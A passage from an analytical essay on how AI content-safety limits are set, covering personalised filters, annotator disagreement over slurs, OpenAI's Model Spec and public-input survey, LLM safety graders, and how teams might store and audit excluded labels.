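If a user asks a chatbot to write a series of abusive messages to a colleague and sincerely regards them as a joke, a perfect personal filter would predict that he considers the request harmless and allow it. The colleague has no setting in that conversation, and neither do the people who might be hurt if a chatbot gives someone instructions for an attack. In such cases a more accurate filter is more dangerous, because it applies the user's view of harm more closely when other people would be the ones harmed.

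Incitement on social media is different because the post exists whether or not a particular user sees it. A man who wants a minority gone can choose to read a call to drive it out, but he can't consent on behalf of the people he may then attack. If a member of that minority hides the post from herself, the man can still read it.

Disabled people described this limitation in *Ignorance is not Bliss* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of filters for ableist abuse based on interviews and focus groups with 23 social media users. One participant had unblocked a harasser to reply, because she knew other people were still seeing the harasser's side. Others valued the relief that blocking gave them. The researchers recommend that filters notify users about some hidden content, such as death threats, since a person who doesn't know about a threat can't take precautions. They also say that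 platforms still have a duty to remove harmful ableist content, even when users have personal tools.

Some harms affect both the user and other people. A false claim about a vaccine may injure the person who believes it and the people he infects. Many individually harmless settings can also cause a public problem together. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that personalised content can create echo chambers and fragment public debate.

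A developer can't let each user decide which harms affect other people. A man who wants a minority expelled may say that a post calling for it hurts nobody. If his view settled the question, any protection for others would depend on his personal preference.

### Settings that only add protection

One response is to set a minimum level of protection for everyone, which users can add to but not reduce. This would stop the man who approves of violence from switching off protections meant for other people. But it would let users adjust their own settings only if they think the minimum allows too much, not if they think it blocks too much.

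If a developer sets the minimum by majority vote in the ten-annotator example, it blocks the reclaimed greeting along with the call to violence, and the three minority members can't restore the greeting. They can hide the coded insult from themselves, but the other seven will still read it and may repeat it. The minority fares badly on both posts, even though the rule seems to offer extra protection to anyone who wants it.

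Heung and colleagues cite evidence of this risk from Oliva and colleagues, who found that automated systems unfamiliar with drag queens' language scored their Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. If a platform built its minimum on such scores, drag queens would be unable to read one another's jokes. Disabled participants had a similar fear about words such as "cripple", which some of them use for themselves. They wanted to exempt friends from a filter and to undo its mistakes. A stricter-only rule would permit both for filters that users had added, but not for the common minimum.

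Adding protection also takes work, which falls mainly on people who already receive abuse. One participant said she was constantly adding new variants of the same ableist phrase to her word filter. Most participants preferred to choose which types of ableism to hide instead of setting an overall level. One man found patronising comments more draining than open hate speech, because he could block the people who posted hate speech. A single slider from mild to strict would serve him badly. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* adds that elaborate settings may mainly benefit people who are comfortable with technology.

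*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* suggests that users subscribe to settings maintained by civil society organisations or community advocates. This would save users work, but the organisation or advocates would choose what users see, and a community can have minorities of its own. The disabled participants disagreed about the phrase "hearing impaired", which some deaf people reject and others use to describe themselves. If a community's advocates added the phrase to a shared filter, the filter would hide posts by members who prefer it.

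These drawbacks depend on how much the common minimum covers. A developer could limit it to content that clearly endangers other people, such as threats and practical help with violence. Default settings could cover everything else. Users could tighten these settings or loosen them, with safeguards where someone might be at risk from the loosening. A nurse could then ask about objects used in self-harm, and a drag queen could turn off a filter that wrongly flags what her friends say.

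Even a narrow fixed minimum relies on a classifier trained on annotators' labels. If the classifier has learned from the seven outsiders' labels to treat the reclaimed greeting as a threat, it will block the greeting under that minimum, and users won't be able to unblock it in their personal settings.

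## Who sets the limits, and what becomes of an excluded label

The company that builds a chatbot usually sets the common minimum for all users, or the limit on which labels a team will keep. Its staff draft a policy, and annotators or automated graders apply it. If the team then discards labels that conflict with the policy, the people who drafted it have decided which disagreements count.

### How OpenAI writes its rules

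OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains models towards it and tests them against it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which nobody using the models can override, from defaults, which users and client businesses can change. For example, a hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb, but a user who wants the chatbot to insult him for fun can generally set aside the default against abuse.

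The hard rules mostly forbid help with catastrophes, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. OpenAI says it adds rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for its broad range of users. It doesn't claim that intelligence alone could settle what is "helpful and safe", because that involves value judgments on which people disagree.

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, many more from departments such as safety, legal and communications have given input, and a cross-company group approves the final text. According to OpenAI, staff often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to write limits down. But these people all chose to work for the same company, so their consensus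 is weak evidence of whether a member of a targeted minority would agree.

Outsiders can read the Spec and object to it, and OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes. But the company also says the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. The commentator thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a rule to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups. Few people would object to that rule, but annotators disagree about whether it covers cases such as a greeting that contains a reclaimed slur. Critics can't contest guidance on such cases if OpenAI keeps it internal.

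### What the company did with public input

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also sought the views of about 1,000 people outside the company, roughly a third of whom lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts to which people might reasonably want different answers, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec.

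The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. If the researchers compared responses two at a time, a random ranking would have scored 50%, so 80% is good but not overwhelming. Some of the agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preference data and not from the Spec. The 80% average could mean that everyone disagreed with the Spec occasionally, or that a fifth of the participants disagreed with it constantly.

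That last difference matters a great deal to perspectivists, but the project wasn't designed to address it. The researchers looked for preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreement among participants can reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and leaves the subject to future research.

Internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI didn't adopt participants' preferences for allowing tailored political content and erotica. There was a reasonable argument for caution, since someone who judges a single political message has no reason to consider how a million of them, each tailored to its reader, might affect an election. Still, because the reviewers could reject participants' preferences, the survey was a form of advice.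 The researchers also didn't check with the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users can't change. A company shouldn't survey the public on whether to help people build bombs, but if it doesn't base its hard rules on public opinion, it needs another justification for them.

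### Harms outside the written categories

The DIVE annotators judged images from a text-to-image system and could choose bias, violence, sexual content or "other" as reasons for harm. They could also add comments in their own words, and did so on about 17% of the images they judged. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) studies these 5,372 comments.

Many comments described dangers outside the three named categories. One annotator worried that a child hanging off a roof might fall. Another thought a picture could trigger trauma in people who had lived through the September 11 attacks. Several pointed out that red paint would look like blood to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. Some annotators objected to the prompt while calling the picture harmless, although the instructions were to focus on the picture.

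Fear was the emotion they mentioned most, 233 times. Nearly half of those mentions concerned violent images. The next largest share concerned images deemed not harmful, and a "safe" label alone would not have recorded that fear.

This is good evidence that a short list written by a small team leaves out things people care about. It is weaker evidence about how many people share any particular concern, because a third of the annotators left no comments, while 90 people left more than 20 each. Those 90 people wrote at least 35% of all comments.

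Some of the additional objections probably don't belong in a safety policy either. Annotators described badly drawn faces as disturbing, and one took a distorted face for a sign of pain. A developer could fairly call these problems of image quality. The comments give policy writers more harms to consider, but someone still has to choose among them. Wang and colleagues sensibly present the comments as a supplement to policy-based evaluation, not a replacement for it.

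Every Black annotator who judged one image involving the n-word called it safe, while every other annotator called it unsafe. Given how the team recruited, there were probably about half a dozen Black annotators and two dozen others. Wang and colleagues connect the result with earlier findings about social experience, but they don't say what reasons the Black annotators gave. Those annotators may have recognised a friendly use of the word, or thought the picture was harmless whatever the prompt said.

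Suppose the team had announced beforehand, in good faith, that any item involving this slur was harmful and that it would discard "safe" labels on such items. The limit would have been explicit, public and easy to apply, but on this image it would have removed every Black annotator's label and kept everyone else's.

### Automated graders

Developers may hope that a language model will apply their policy more evenly than people do. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-7B as safety graders. Each model received a prompt, usually adapted from the DICES dataset, and a demographic profile with details such as gender, ethnicity, age and education. It then returned a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

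GPT-4o's average score was 0.36 for profiles aged 18 to 25 and 0.46 for those aged 40 or over. It was 0.38 for Asian profiles and 0.43 for White ones. The other two models' scores differed in the same directions.

These differences are hard to interpret. The instructions were to rate the safety of a query "under the given demographic context", so a model might have rated how an older person would judge the request, or how risky the request would be if an older person made it. Each prompt also seems to have kept a single profile, so the averages may partly reflect different prompts. No people labelled anything for the study, so it can't show whether older or Asian annotators would have agreed with the scores given on their behalf.

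The study's main measure of demographic sensitivity deserves little weight. Naseem and colleagues report GPT-4o's result as 0.119 in one place and 0.092 in another. Their formula averages the squared distances between each group's score and the overall score, so two equally weighted groups with averages 0.1 apart would produce a value of only 0.0025.

The disagreement between the graders is more informative. Their rankings of the prompts by risk had an average correlation of 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On this measure, two graders would agree about which of two prompts was riskier roughly 73% of the time. A developer could therefore change which items count as unsafe by replacing one of these graders with another, without editing the policy. All three models were old by 2026, and newer ones may agree more closely, but agreement among models wouldn't show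 that their ratings reflect the views of the people a post insults.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with the model that applied its Spec. Its example is a rule that the chatbot should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different models can interpret this rule differently and rank the same answers in different orders. When a developer excludes a label because an automated grader marked it as breaking the policy, whoever chose and trained the grader is partly making that decision.

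### When a company changes its rules

In January 2025, Meta changed its hateful conduct rules to let Facebook and Instagram users call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation.

An annotator who labelled such a post "safe" in December 2024 would have been wrong under Meta's old rules. By February 2025 that label would have been correct and "unsafe" would have been wrong, although neither the post nor its effect on the people it insulted had changed. Meta didn't need those people's consent to move the limit, but its critics could quote the new wording because the company had published it.

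OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also announced a major revision to the company's rules, emphasising users' freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. A company may have good reasons to relax a rule, for instance if it finds that the rule blocks friendly uses of a slur. Whether or not the change is wise, the team may then need the labels it discarded under the old rule.

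### Where a limit could get its authority

A developer can take limits from the law, the people a harm affects, experts or public deliberation instead of setting them on its own authority. Each of these sources has an advantage that the others lack.

| Source of the limit | Best case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law | It binds every developer, and courts can hear challenges | It permits much harmful speech and differs between countries |
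| Affected groups | They bear the harm and often understand the language best | Members disagree, and someone must choose who speaks for them |
| Experts | They can foresee dangers that other people would miss | Knowing the size of a risk doesn't settle whether to accept it |
| Public deliberation | People who must live with a limit can hear one another's reasons | A prejudiced majority may remain prejudiced |
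| The developer | It knows the system and can correct a rule quickly | It has a commercial interest in the outcome |

The law is a natural starting point for setting limits, and OpenAI's hard rules already draw on it, but it varies by country and doesn't cover every kind of harm. A post calling for a minority's expulsion can be a crime in Germany and protected speech in the United States, so a developer that relied only on the law would have to block it in one country and allow it in the other. The law would also offer little guidance on a question about self-harm, which usually breaks no law.

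Members of the group a slur targets have a strong claim to be heard first on what it means. But Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting minorities' opinions can place an undue burden on them, especially if the resulting system serves them no better than before. Consulting them also takes the developer time, and Fleisig and colleagues observe that researchers face pressure to collect data quickly. Under that pressure, a company might consult whichever advocates are easiest to reach and present their views as the community's.

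Experts are most useful when the danger is technical. A chemist can explain what a set of instructions would enable someone to make. But she can't determine from her training how much of that danger a society should accept so that students can learn chemistry, and she has no more right than anyone else to decide it.

People could settle that sort of trade-off better by discussing it than by answering a survey. OpenAI concedes that its participants judged differences between responses in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. None of them had to explain to someone from a threatened group why a threat should stay up. Fleisig and colleagues cite Edenberg and Wood, who observe that free societies never stop disagreeing about basic moral questions but still find fair terms for living together. Those terms have to include some protection that a majority can't vote away, or deliberation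 will only make the majority's prejudice look more legitimate.

A developer that defers to all these people must still turn their conclusions into instructions, and it has its own interests. The Model Spec opens with three goals, which include preventing serious harm and maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate". Wang and colleagues note that industry evaluations also consider legal liability, so the party at risk may be the company. If annotators aren't told this, they may think their "unsafe" labels protect users when the labels are protecting the company from a lawsuit.

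Setting a limit involves several decisions, so dividing the work makes sense. People who use a word can explain what it means, experts can estimate a danger, and legislators or a deliberating public can decide which risks nobody may impose on others. The developer can then write and test the rule, but shouldn't be the only judge of complaints about it.

### Deleting, storing or reopening an excluded label

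In the example of the blanket rule on slurs, the team has excluded every Black annotator's "safe" label. If it deletes those labels, the published data will show a unanimous "unsafe", and readers will not be able to tell that anyone disagreed.

Deletion still has advantages. A label can be sensitive when stored with the annotator's ethnicity or score for racist beliefs. Published labels that approve of violence can help others train a filter that permits it. If an annotator withdraws consent, the team should delete her data. But as a general policy, deletion prevents anyone from checking whether the limit removed the labels it was meant to.

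The team could instead keep the labels on file and mark them so that its training program skips them. To be useful, the file should include the rule that excluded each label, the rule's date, and anything the annotator wrote. Fleisig and colleagues also want teams to document how they selected annotators, how many items each one labelled, and how they filtered people out. With those details, a later researcher could tell whether fifty excluded labels came from fifty people or from one.

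A label kept out of training still affects the system if the team uses it to choose the threshold at which a filter blocks posts, or to decide which annotators to hire again. A team that says it has excluded a view should therefore name the steps where it did so.

Fleisig and colleagues connect the preservation of individual labels with what Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star call retrievability in their 2000 book, *Sorting Things Out*. A retrievable classification system retains the voices of the people who did the classifying, which gives it "maximum political flexibility". Later users can reconsider a category when institutions or values change if the system has stored the judgments behind it. Otherwise they are stuck with the decision and have no record of who made it.

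If the team has kept the excluded labels and later doubts its rule about the slur, it can restore half a dozen judgments and immediately see that annotators had split along ethnic lines. Without those labels, it would have to recruit new annotators to discover the split, and it might never suspect there was one.

People with worse motives could use the same flexibility. A company that relaxed its rules on threats could restore the labels of annotators who approved of threats and quickly train a new filter. A record of why the team had excluded those labels would make the reversal easier to expose, but it wouldn't prevent it. Teams could reduce the risk by separately storing labels that express approval of violence and restricting who may use them.

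Stored labels also do little good if only the team that excluded them can see them. An independent auditor with confidential access would check whose labels the limit removed. If a rule against approving of violence had mostly removed labels by annotators from one ethnic group, the auditor would have a reason to read the posts they had labeled. An annotator could also appeal by explaining her label and asking the team to restore it. The man who wants a minority gone could appeal too, but he would lose because his explanation would confirm that the rule applied to him. Users whose posts the filter wrongly blocks also need a way to complain, since they may be the first to notice that a rule isn't working as intended.

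Reviewing excluded labels need not take long. DIVE's annotators made about 32,000 judgments. If a limit excluded 1% of them, or about 320, two reviewers splitting the work at five minutes per label would finish in less than two working days. A platform with millions of labels would have to check a sample, and it should concentrate on items where the limit removed every label from a particular group.

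OpenAI has done part of this by publishing a dataset of the public's input from its survey. Other researchers can use it to study preferences the company rejected and to argue for rules it didn't adopt. This allows a partial audit, but the researchers can't make the company reconsider.

How much anyone can recover also depends on what the team asked annotators. DIVE's form didn't ask for reasons for "safe" labels, so a reviewer could see that every Black annotator had labeled the image with the slur as "safe" but not know why. A team that intends to hear appeals should ask for those reasons when it collects the labels.
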